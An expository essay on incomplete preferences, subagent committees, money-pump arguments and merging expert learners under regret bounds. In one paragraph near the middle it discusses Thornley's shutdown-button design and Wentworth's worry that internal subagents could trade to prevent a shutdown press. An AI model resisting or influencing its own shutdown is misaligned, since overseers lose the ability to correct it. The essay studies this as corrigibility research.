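If Ana and Ben can each veto any change to the heater, their household still has some preferences. For example, both would agree to cool the house from 25 degrees to 22. But no utility function over temperatures reproduces the household's preferences. In the 1940s, mathematicians worked out exactly which preferences fit a utility function. Their result gives a test of unity in behaviour that, unlike the agency measure, doesn't depend on a programming language.

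### The expected-utility axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that compares lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of a week by the sea and a 30% chance of a week at home. We write $X\succeq Y$ if the agent finds $X$ at least as good as $Y$, and $X\succ Y$ if it finds $X$ strictly better. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $X\succeq Y$ or $Y\succeq X$, or both.
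- Transitivity: if $X\succeq Y$ and $Y\succeq Z$, then $X\succeq Z$.
- Independence: if $X\succ Y$, then a chance $p$ of $X$ and otherwise $Z$ is better than the same chance of $Y$ and otherwise $Z$.
- Continuity: if $X\succ Y\succ Z$, then some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and some other mixture of them is worse than $Y$.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ with

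$$X\succeq Y\iff \mathbb{E}_X[u]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_Y[u]$$

The function is unique except for the choice of its zero and its unit.

The utilities come from the agent's own choices. Suppose a traveller likes the sea best, then the mountains, then staying at home. We give the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, and ask her to choose between the mountains for certain and a lottery that gives her the sea with probability $p$ and home otherwise. Completeness means she has an answer for every $p$, and continuity means her answer changes at some value of $p$. If that value is 0.7, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. Independence lets us replace the mountains with the 70% lottery wherever they appear, so an even chance of sea or mountains has a utility of 0.85.

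The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later found axioms from which one can derive both the agent's probabilities and its utilities. These axioms come closer to a test of whether the agent has one utility function and one set of beliefs.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but it rules out what the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, will take the first if an eleventh bill is added to it. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Completeness looks harmless because an agent with such a gap will still choose something if it has to. *Incomplete preferences and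 rational framing effects* (2022) nonetheless calls completeness a dubious requirement of rationality, partly because it rules out these gaps.

Robert Aumann dropped the axiom in 1962. He showed that a single utility function can still agree with every preference the agent has, but such a function also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of utility functions $\mathcal{U}$ recovers the preferences exactly, given the other axioms and a suitable form of continuity:

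$$X\succeq Y\iff \mathbb{E}_X[u]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_Y[u]\quad\text{for every } u\in\mathcal{U}$$

The agent has a preference only where all the functions agree, and it has a gap wherever they disagree. Thornley gives an example about careers in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, a post discussed below. The agent cares about love of the work and about money, but the weight it gives to love of the work can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

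| Career | Love | Money | Score if love weighs 0.4 | Score if love weighs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountant with a pay rise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The pay rise makes accountancy better under every weighting, yet neither version of it beats music or loses to it.

Gaps can also come from beliefs. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) removes completeness from a set of axioms that covers both beliefs and values. The result is a convex set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world, as the value of an umbrella depends on the weather. At least one member of the set must be an ordinary pair of one probability distribution and one utility function, but the whole set consists of such pairs only under a further axiom. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) defines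 separate measures for the incompleteness of an agent's beliefs and of its tastes.

A set of distributions doesn't have to leave gaps in an agent's preferences, however. In the earlier example of a coin with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, the heads ticket was worth between 4 and 6 coins, so an agent that needed unanimity would have no preference between the ticket and a fixed 4.5 coins. The infra-Bayesian agent compares worst cases, so it takes the 4.5 coins over a ticket that might be worth only 4. Its preferences are complete but break independence, so a failed axiom doesn't prove that there are several agents. If we replace each option by the tails ticket with probability one half, the worst case is 4.25 coins for the fixed payment and 5 for the heads ticket, so the agent now prefers the heads ticket.

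### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) interprets gaps in an agent's preferences as disagreements between sub-agents. His example is an agent that prefers a pizza with any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it has. Its preferences contain no cycles, so it never pays for a series of trades that leaves it with the pizza it started with.

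A committee of two behaves in the same way if every change needs both votes. One member wants pepperoni, with or without mushroom, and the other wants mushroom, with or without pepperoni. Each vetoes any change that removes the topping they want. Ranking all the pizzas in a single order, with mushroom above pepperoni or the other way round, would credit the agent with a preference it doesn't have. Wentworth argues that any preferences over finitely many options, if they contain no cycles, match those of some committee that requires unanimity.

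The smallest committee that can represent the preferences has as many members as their order dimension. This is the smallest number of scales on which we can score every option so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. The pizza example needs two scales. With ten toppings, each loved by a different member, there are 1,024 possible pizzas and the order dimension is ten.

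The order dimension is the smallest number of committee members who could produce the preferences, which can be fewer than the number of people involved. A hundred pizzas with a gap between every two need only two members, one who ranks them in some order and another who ranks them in reverse. Adding a person also doesn't always raise the dimension. If Cleo moves in with Ana and Ben, wants the house at 20 degrees, and gets a veto, the household's preferences stay the same because Ana or Ben already objects to every change that Cleo would object to. Their order dimension is still two.

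The number of members also depends on how we represent the gaps. In a discussion with Wentworth, Sami Petersen used a theorem by Richard Bradley that represents incomplete preferences by the set of all complete rankings compatible with them. For the careers above there are five, because music can come first, tie with the better-paid accountancy job, fall between the two accountancy jobs, tie with the worse-paid one, or come last. Wentworth considered the full set unnecessary. Two rankings, one with music first and one with music last, are enough to produce the same gaps.

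Wentworth suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee in most situations. He would bet that a complete scan of a brain would reveal several optimizers negotiating with each other rather than one. The theorem gives little support for this bet, because it shows only that a committee would make the same choices, and a single person who cannot compare an egg with an album would make them too.

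### Why a market has no utility function

Wentworth's main example of a real committee is a financial market. Suppose Carla keeps 80% of her money in shares and Dev keeps 20% of his. If Carla has 75 coins and Dev has 25, together they hold 65 coins' worth of shares. If past trades had gone the other way, leaving Dev with 75 coins and Carla with 25, they would hold only 35 coins' worth at the same prices. An outsider who sees only the prices can't predict what the pair will hold, because that also depends on how past trades divided the money between them.

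The distribution of wealth is a hidden state of the market. The market has no preference between Carla being rich and Dev being rich, since whoever is richer would veto giving the money to the other. Economists say such a market has no representative agent.

The same method works for other choices that depend on the past. If someone prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia, we can treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. A traveller can't get directly from one to the other, so there is a gap between them and a committee can again represent the preferences. All this applies to choices whose results are certain. Wentworth conjectured that under uncertainty the members would be Bayesian agents with their own utilities, but he had not tried to prove it.

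### Why the members would sign a contract

The committee's weakness is that its two members' vetoes can block a series of trades that would leave both better off. Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that the members would use contracts to avoid this, and he describes the debate in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the argument with a new pizza example, in which the two members are David and John.

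| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. A utility function can't represent the missing preferences as ties, because anchovy would tie with both mushroom and pepperoni, making those two tie with each other even though John and David both prefer pepperoni.

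Suppose John could agree to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David could agree to swap anchovy for pepperoni. To see the effect of this agreement, imagine 1,000 evenings, half starting with a mushroom pizza and half with an anchovy pizza. They get one swap offer each evening, which is for pepperoni 60% of the time, anchovy 20% and cheese 20%. On average, they get an offer of anchovy on 100 of the mushroom evenings and an offer of pepperoni on 300 of the anchovy evenings.

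| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 200 | 500 | 300 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Both give up these vetoes | 100 | 300 | 600 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 1/3 | 100 | 500 | 400 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

If both give up their vetoes outright, David loses, because anchovy turns into pepperoni three times as often as mushroom turns into anchovy. They can fix this with a random draw when they sign the contract, so that David gives up his veto with probability one third. In expectation, the number of anchovy evenings then stays at 500 and 100 evenings move from mushroom to pepperoni, so both members gain.

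The new policy also fits a single agent. If we count David's utility twice and John's once, cheese is worth 0, mushroom 4, pepperoni and anchovy 7 each, and sausage 12. An agent with these utilities would always swap mushroom for anchovy and wouldn't care whether it swapped anchovy for pepperoni, so the contract is optimal for it however the draw turns out. With both vetoes in place, the committee refused to trade a topping worth 4 for a topping worth 7 on a hundred evenings.

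Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any system that prefers $B$ to $A$ but has no preference between $C$ and either of them. They call such preferences strongly incomplete and argue that a random contract can always move some probability from $A$ to $B$. Without such a trio, we can group options between which the system has no preference, then rank and number the groups to get a utility function. A committee that can make such contracts therefore has no reason to keep strongly incomplete preferences, and it ends up acting as one utility maximiser.

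They present this as a sketch, and it depends on several conditions. The members need similar beliefs about the offers to come. If David expects eight offers of pepperoni for each offer of anchovy, he will accept a probability of at most one quarter. If John expects equal numbers, he wants at least one half, so this contract fails, though a side bet might make it work. Even with shared beliefs, David and John could fail to agree on a probability, since any value between 1/6 and 2/3 benefits both in the table's example. The contract must also be binding, because David will regret it on an evening when he has to hand over his anchovy pizza.

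Commenters raised two more conditions. The relevant trades must have some chance of happening, which excludes many irreversible situations, and someone must do the work of drawing up the contract. For instance, neighbours who block each other's building projects could each agree to hold back their objections with some probability, but somebody has to work out the probabilities and convince everyone the deal is fair. Wentworth and Lorell answer that anyone who arranged such deals could keep a share of the gains, so there is money to be made in a market without a representative agent. That is a reason to look for unexploited contracts, but the work of arranging them could equally explain why they remain unsigned.

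### Money pumps

The contract argument is one of a family of arguments meant to show that an agent loses something unless it satisfies the axioms. In the standard case, which philosophers call a money pump, a trader takes money from someone whose preferences run in a circle, such as the shopper choosing among tea, coffee and juice. The shopper will pay a penny to swap juice for coffee, another to swap coffee for tea and a third to swap tea for juice. He ends up with the juice he started with and has lost three pennies.

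A money pump that exploits preference gaps is harder to build. Suppose the pizza committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either one. It holds pepperoni, and a trader offers to swap it for anchovy and then to swap the anchovy for mushroom. If the committee chooses at random whenever it has no preference, it may accept both swaps and end up with mushroom when it could have kept pepperoni. A committee whose members can veto swaps would keep the pepperoni. But if it starts with mushroom, and the trader offers to swap that for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni, it refuses the first swap and misses the chance to get pepperoni.

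Thornley replies that an agent with gaps doesn't have to follow either rule. It can compare whole sequences of trades and rule out any sequence if another available one has a result that is at least as good on all of its utility functions and better on at least one. It can then pick freely from the remaining sequences.

| Rule where there is a gap | Starts with pepperoni, offered anchovy, then mushroom | Starts with mushroom, offered anchovy, then pepperoni |
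|---|---|---|
| Choose at random each time | May end with mushroom | May end with mushroom |
| Keep what you have | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| Rule out worse sequences | Pepperoni or anchovy | Pepperoni or anchovy |

The agent in the last row never takes a loss it could have foreseen, but still has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, had already shown that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still avoid money pumps, without missing opportunities for gain.

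Wentworth objected that an agent may plan ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley answered that it can treat the future as a lottery. Suppose the committee has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy. If it swaps, there is a chance $c$ that it will then be offered pepperoni, which it would accept. On average, the swap gives David $3-c$ instead of 1, so he always gains, and gives John $1+2c$ instead of 2. If $c$ is at least one half, John does no worse, so the rule requires the swap. If $c$ is 0.4, John expects to lose, so the committee has a gap in its preferences and keeping the mushroom is no mistake.

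A commenter found this unsatisfying. The swap leads either to pepperoni, which the committee prefers to mushroom, or to anchovy, which it doesn't rank below mushroom, so it seems that the committee should always take it. Thornley replied that this principle leads to cycles. Imagine that a coin toss decides between prizes for the person with the egg and the album:

1. The album for certain beats "the album minus a dollar on heads, the egg plus a dollar on tails".
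2. That gamble beats the egg for certain.
3. The egg for certain beats "the egg minus a dollar on heads, the album plus a dollar on tails".
4. That gamble beats the album for certain.

In each comparison, one side of the coin gives a better prize and the other gives a prize the person can't compare with the alternative. An agent that followed the principle would therefore have preferences that run in a cycle from the album through three other options and back to the album, and money pumps exploit such cycles.

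Thornley also objects to Wentworth and Lorell's argument that an agent that can foresee a better sequence of trades will take it without completing its preferences, while an agent that can't foresee it won't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. The contract argument then applies mainly when something with foresight, such as a designer or an evolutionary process, sets the preferences of an agent that trades without it. Even then, completing the preferences doesn't always help. Suppose an agent must choose the egg or the album. Half the time, choosing the album leads to an offer of the egg plus a dollar, and the other half, choosing the egg leads to an offer of the album plus a dollar. If the agent can't tell which case it is in, then half the time it will miss a better version of what it chose, whatever its designer commits it to.

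He acknowledges a weakness in his defence. An agent with gaps in its preferences has no reason to fill them, but it may have no reason to keep them either. If something made it prefer the egg to the album, or the album to the egg, its later choices would still be acceptable by its original standards.

### Does the agent complete its preferences by planning?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved theorems about choosing among whole plans. His rule first selects the plans that the agent finds acceptable now, then discards any that an earlier comparison ranked strictly below another of them. An agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from the end of its decision tree never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds under uncertainty too, even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it, as in a sequential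 version of the Newcomb problem with transparent boxes. The preferences don't need to be transitive, provided no cycle contains a strict preference.

The agent might still gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. He argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows its decision tree or has probabilities for the parts it doesn't know. If options it never considered can appear, trammelling may occur to some extent, but the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits it.

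Petersen illustrated the point with a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay. Wentworth argued that the agent completes its preferences at the start, because from then on it acts as an agent with complete preferences would. Petersen replied that the same agent, offered the same choice again, might take the water.

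Both descriptions fit the mule, but they concern different evidence. If an agent can randomise and avoids every plan that is worse for all its utility functions, it will maximise some weighted sum of those functions, so one utility function can fit everything it does in a single run. To detect a gap in its preferences, an observer would have to know what else the agent might have done, or see several runs from the same starting point.

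The two sides also disagree about who would want a contract. In the pizza example, both David and John gain from one because their vetoes lead to a bad policy. Thornley's rule would also exclude that policy, since another policy in the table gives both members more. Once the agent chooses among plans that nobody can improve for every member, the members may still want to bargain over which plan it picks. But Petersen points out that the whole agent's reason to commit itself must come from its own preferences, and it has no preference between those plans. Wentworth thinks an agent with gaps would commit itself to whatever its imagined members would agree on, though he hadn't worked out the mathematics.

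Wentworth and Lorell's contract argument depends on members that keep what they have until a contract changes it, and on members or a designer able to bind future choices. Thornley and Petersen's argument depends on an agent that chooses freely where its preferences have gaps, compares whole plans and carries out the plan it chooses. A committee of people fits the contract argument better, because each member can gain or lose from a deal. For a single system with one set of incomplete preferences, the members may only be a way of writing the preferences down, in which case there are no separate parties to agree to a contract.

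### Evidence rather than proof

Thornley argues that the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety have often cited don't exist. These theorems are supposed to show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose something worse, by its own standards, than another available option. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms of expected utility theory, but the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they depend on his disputed argument for completeness.

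Kosoy accepts that the axioms are open to doubt, but she doesn't consider this a serious problem for her programme. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she treats the theorems as evidence for expected utility. She argues that we should be more confident that a narrow mathematical object is useful when a few natural assumptions lead to it. In her view, objections to a single assumption miss the point, because nobody should expect a conclusive proof that expected utility is philosophically correct.

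She puts more weight on the theories that expected utility supports, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. She starts from plausible assumptions, builds a theory, and checks whether it is rich, explanatory, useful in practice and consistent with other knowledge. This is a stronger argument than the axioms alone, because a flaw in one money-pump argument doesn't refute a theory that has worked in many fields. However, it supports expected utility as a modelling tool and is weaker evidence about whether a particular system has gaps in its preferences.

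Kosoy also rejects the objection that humans have no utility function. People usually change their behavior when they learn it was irrational, so she attributes the irrationality to limited information, limited computation or noise. This explanation works well for the shopper, who would probably revise his ranking after losing a few pennies. It is less convincing for the person with the egg and the album, who may understand the situation perfectly and still have no preference.

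She does accept departures from the standard model that solve a concrete problem, such as infra-Bayesianism, quantilization and Nash bargaining. In quantilization, an agent picks at random from some top fraction of its options instead of taking the best. Nash bargaining maximises the product of several parties' utilities. For David and John, with utilities measured from what each gets without a deal, this would mean David gives up his veto with probability 5/12. All three departures can still be written in terms of expected utility. Infra-Bayesianism, for instance, becomes a game against an opponent called Murphy who tries to make the agent do badly.

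Thornley wants to use preference gaps to design a machine that neither resists nor seeks the press of its own shutdown button. A machine with complete preferences will usually have a preference about whether the button is pressed, and so some reason to interfere. A machine with a gap between the two outcomes might not use any resources to influence the button, even if one outcome became slightly better. Wentworth doubts that this would last, because if we represent the gap by two sub-agents, one that wants the button pressed and one that doesn't, they could trade, agreeing to press it in some situations and prevent the press in others.

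## Can several specialised learners be merged into one?

David and John disagreed about what they wanted, but specialists can share a goal and differ only in what they know, as a company's lawyer and engineer might. If such specialists can always be combined into one learner that does nearly as well as each of them, then differences in knowledge give a general agent no lasting reason to have separate parts.

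*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes two forms that general intelligence might take. A compact one runs a single algorithm that works well in every domain that matters in practice. An ensemble combines many narrow optimisers and has some procedure for choosing among them or creating new ones. The post classes AIXI as non-compact although its formula is short, presumably because the formula uses every possible program. So an ensemble can still have one policy and one prior. Learning theorists have worked out how much performance a learner loses when it is built this way.

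### Merging predictors

Suppose 1,000 forecasters each state a probability of rain every day. A Bayesian can treat each forecaster as a hypothesis with a starting weight $w_i$ of 1/1,000. Let $P_i(x)$ be the probability that forecaster $i$ gave to the whole record of wet and dry days $x$. The Bayesian mixture gives that record the probability

$$M(x)=\sum_j w_j P_j(x)\;\ge\; w_i P_i(x)$$

since a sum of terms that are never negative is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

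$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 P_i(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left side is the mixture's total surprise in bits, and the first term on the right is the forecaster's. The last term is the most extra surprise the mixture can have from not knowing in advance which forecaster to trust. For 1,000 equally weighted forecasters, it is about 10 bits. If the best of them has a total surprise of 5,000 bits after 10,000 days, the mixture has at most 5,010, regardless of the weather.

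The same fixed penalty limits the losses of a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false. Demski and Garrabrant describe the weights as trust. A forecaster gains trust whenever it predicts better than the mixture, so the mixture would copy that forecaster exactly before the mixture fell behind by more than the bound.

The bound compares the mixture with the best single forecaster, but specialists are good at different things. Suppose the questions come in 20 labelled subjects, such as rain, wheat prices and football. We can add a hypothesis for every way of assigning one forecaster to each subject. There are $10^{60}$ such assignments, but the penalty is only the logarithm of that number, about 200 bits, or 10 per subject. We don't have to list the assignments, because using a separate mixture for each subject gives the same predictions. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017)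 similarly treats complicated forecasting strategies as mixtures of simple ones with a suitable prior.

Merging therefore costs very little accuracy. It can cost a lot of computation, since the mixture has to run all 1,000 forecasters every day.

### When the experts recommend choices

Many experts recommend a choice instead of giving a probability. Suppose each recommendation turns out to have a loss between 0 and 1, and that we learn the losses of all the recommendations after each round. The Hedge algorithm, by Freund and Schapire, follows expert $i$ with a probability proportional to

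$$w_i\,e^{-\eta L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the expert's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate. If the loss is surprise, measured with natural logarithms, and $\eta=1$, these are the Bayesian weights, as *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) points out.

For other losses, the learning rate has to be lower. With $N$ equally weighted experts, Hedge's regret has two parts. One is the counterpart of the Bayesian penalty and is at most $\ln N/\eta$. The other arises because Hedge suffers the average of the experts' losses, which is more than the loss in the Bayesian calculation by up to $\eta/8$ per round. A low rate makes Hedge slow to learn, and a high rate makes it overreact to luck. The best compromise for $T$ rounds is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which makes the two parts equal and gives the bound quoted in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing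 Environment* (2022):

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

| Experts | Rounds | Regret at most | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 186 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 263 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,858 | 0.0019 |

Multiplying the number of experts by a thousand raises the bound by only about 40%. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate than $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018). An agent that doesn't know $T$ in advance can keep this rate by lowering $\eta$ as it goes. In easy cases, following the expert with the best record can do much better, but that method has no guarantee when an adversary chooses the losses.

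### Worlds that react

Regret has a narrower meaning in these bounds than before. This version, sometimes called external regret, compares the agent with the best expert on the losses that actually occurred, as if the world would have behaved the same way whichever expert the agent had followed.

De Farias and Megiddo, in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, use two cases to explain what they call a reactive environment. A driver choosing a route to work has almost no effect on the traffic, so ignoring that effect is reasonable. An airline setting its fares does affect its environment, because its rivals respond.

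The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what goes wrong. In each round, the agent and its opponent each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 coins if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move.

In each round, defecting earns more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. An algorithm like Hedge therefore learns to follow an expert that always defects. An agent that always defects earns 104 coins in 100 rounds. No other expert would have earned more against the same moves by the opponent, so the agent's external regret is zero. But an agent that always cooperated would have earned 300 coins, because the opponent would have moved differently.

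Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that external regret compares the agent's moves with alternatives as if the opponent would not react to the change, which is impossible when the opponent adapts. An algorithm can even exploit this flaw to keep its regret low. If some action makes the opponent punish every possible move in the next round, an agent that keeps repeating it loses heavily, but its regret stops growing because every alternative move is assigned the same loss. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds that external regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

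Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead. Let $f_t$ be the loss in round $t$, which can depend on every action up to then, and let $X_1,\dots,X_T$ be the agent's actions. Compared with the best fixed action $y$, policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

In the second term, the world reacts to the rival's actions. If missing coins count as losses, the policy regret in the example is 300 − 104 = 196. This is closer to Kosoy's definition of regret, in which the environment also responds to the better policy, but policy regret covers only a limited set of rivals.

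### When one trial is fatal

No agent can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof by Arora and colleagues resembles the argument about the red and green doors. With ten actions, the agent chooses some action $y$ first with a probability of at least one tenth. If starting with $y$ leads to a loss of 1 in every later round, and starting with any other action leads to no loss, the agent's expected loss over 10,000 rounds is about 1,000 or more. Always choosing any other action would have led to no loss. The external regret is zero, because after the first round every action has the same loss.

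De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, give an example where merging experts goes much worse. The agent and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins a coin if the choices differ and loses one if they match. The opponent has a secret string of ten choices and plays at random for the first ten rounds. If the agent's first ten choices match the secret string, the opponent then plays tails forever. Otherwise, it keeps playing at random.

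Suppose there are 1,024 experts, one for each possible string, and each plays its own string and then heads forever. The expert with the secret string would earn about 9,990 coins in 10,000 rounds. If the secret string is random, an agent that doesn't know which expert to follow has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the right one, so it can expect to earn about 10 coins. The first ten rounds give it no information about the string, and it can't correct a wrong choice afterwards. For comparison, a mixture of 1,024 predictors would lose at most 10 bits more than the best of them.

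The agent's earlier mistakes can also change how well an expert's advice works. An opponent might cooperate until the agent defects once, and then defect forever. If the agent follows the defecting expert for even one round, the cooperative expert's advice becomes worthless. De Farias and Megiddo conclude that an agent can't, in general, learn what it would have earned by following an expert from the beginning.

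### Environments that forget

The situation is better if the effects of past actions wear off. Tit-for-Tat responds only to its opponent's last move, so an agent can find out how Tit-for-Tat responds to an expert by following that expert for several rounds in a row. The table shows the average earnings when the agent switches from defecting to cooperating, and vice versa.

| Length of trial in rounds | Coins per round when switching to cooperation | Coins per round when switching to defection |
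|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 1.04 |

Trials must last at least four rounds to rank the experts correctly, but an agent doesn't usually know how long the environment's memory is. De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm therefore lengthens the trials over time. The $n$th time it picks a given expert, it follows that expert for $n$ rounds. In phase $i$ it picks an expert at random with probability $1/i$, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average reward so far. It counts only the rewards received while each expert was in control, without estimating what the others might have received.

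The agent's average reward provably matches that of the best expert eventually if the opponent is flexible. An opponent is flexible if an expert's average reward over a long stretch approaches the same value whatever happened beforehand. Flexibility depends on the expert as well as the opponent. Tit-for-Tat is flexible towards an expert that always cooperates, but not towards an expert that also plays Tit-for-Tat, because two players who copy each other keep defecting after any round in which both defected.

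Their second paper deals with speed. If the agent tries a random expert with probability $1/i$ in phase $i$, it can expect only about 14 such trials in its first million phases, and the number of phases it needs can grow exponentially with the number of experts. If the probability is $1/\sqrt i$ instead, it can expect about 2,000 trials, and the number of phases needed grows only polynomially. An agent that did all its exploring at the beginning would miss any later change in how the environment responds.

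Arora and colleagues give a bound for an adversary whose losses depend on the present action and the previous $m$. Their method takes an ordinary algorithm and makes it repeat each action for a whole batch of rounds. Only the first $m$ rounds of a batch still reflect the action before it. Longer batches waste fewer rounds in this way, but they also leave fewer occasions to learn. With the best compromise, policy regret over $k$ actions is at most about

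$$(m+1)\,(7k\ln k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

Over a million rounds, with ten actions and a memory of one round, the method uses batches of about 18 rounds, and the regret bound is 0.11 per round. Over a billion rounds, the batches grow to about 184 rounds and the bound falls to 0.011. The per-round bound falls more slowly than it does for Hedge, whose bound on total regret grows as $\sqrt T$, but the agent still learns.

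The merger can even include every computer program. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, treat all programs as experts and give the chosen program control for longer and longer periods. Their algorithm is computable, unlike AIXI, because it considers only finitely many programs at a time and gradually adds more. It does almost as well as any computable strategy if each strategy is judged only from the situations that the algorithm's own earlier choices have produced. This comparison, like asymptotic optimality, ignores the harm done by the algorithm's past mistakes.

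The guaranteed convergence is also very slow. The shortfall per step shrinks as $t^{-1/10}$, so even ignoring constants it takes ten billion steps to fall to 0.1. Poland and Hutter say that a better analysis brings the rate close to $t^{-1/3}$, which would reduce this to a little over a thousand steps.

### The argument for absorption

The post *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that a sufficiently general intelligence would absorb the skills of all others. It replies to a tweet in which Seb Krier, who writes about AI policy, claims that most innovations come from cooperation and competition between many people, and that people therefore overrate individual intelligence.

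According to the post, people depend on markets because they can't merge. They can't copy knowledge between brains, teaching is slow and loses detail, and nobody can use their brain for law and medicine at the same time. Prices exist because information about what people want and can produce is scattered, and contracts because people can't check each other's commitments directly. These limits need not apply to a machine that can copy the relevant part of another machine's memory. The author therefore asks why such machines would stay separate enough to need trade, and compares trade inside a unified intelligence to trade between the two halves of a brain.

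The post appeals to Solomonoff induction and AIXI as ideal models of a mind that combines other minds and does almost as well as each of them at any task. The mixture bound strongly supports this claim for prediction, since it holds against every computable predictor, even if the world itself is not computable. For action, the claim needs conditions that the post doesn't mention. In the game with the secret string, no combination of the 1,024 experts can do almost as well as the best one, however much computing power it has.

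The author also appeals to experience with AI. The same few large models were the best at nearly every task that AI could do well, with exceptions such as Go, and new versions soon gained whatever advantage a specialised system had. This is evidence that merging skills works in practice on many tasks, but it bears little on the formal question, because most of those tasks have no traps and allow many attempts.

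### Limited context and memory

Several commenters objected that even a very capable system needs information about the particular job, and that giving it this information turns it into a specialist. One model may be the best at nearly everything, but not all at once, because each task needs its own context (the text or other material the model works from). Copies of a model can share contexts only until they run out of room for them. One commenter guessed that the number of important new contexts would always grow at least as fast as a single system's capacity to learn them.

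The author answered that a machine can hold the experience needed for two jobs and switch between them when told which one to do. It usually needs to share only a summary of what it knows, though something like a random password has to be shared in full. The knowledge specific to a job is mostly who the clients and colleagues are and what they want. People become competent in most jobs within six months to three years, and much of what they learn is general skill that the machine would already have.

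Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, study a learner that meets $k$ tasks one after another, can draw unlimited examples from each, and must do well on all of them at the end. Keeping a separate learner for each task would require memory that grows in proportion to $k$. Chen and colleagues prove that, for some classes of tasks, a single learner's memory must grow in proportion to $k$ too.

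This happens even though a single short rule fits all the tasks. The proof treats memory as a message from the learner's past to its future. Suppose Alice learns the first 1,000 tasks, each a short list of items marked "yes". Bob then learns one more task, a very long list of items marked "no", drawn from the same range of items as one of Alice's tasks. At the end, Charlie has to tell a "yes" item from a "no" item in that range, knowing only what Bob passes on. Alice can't know which of her tasks will matter, so she has to send something about each one unless Bob passes on a huge list of his own.

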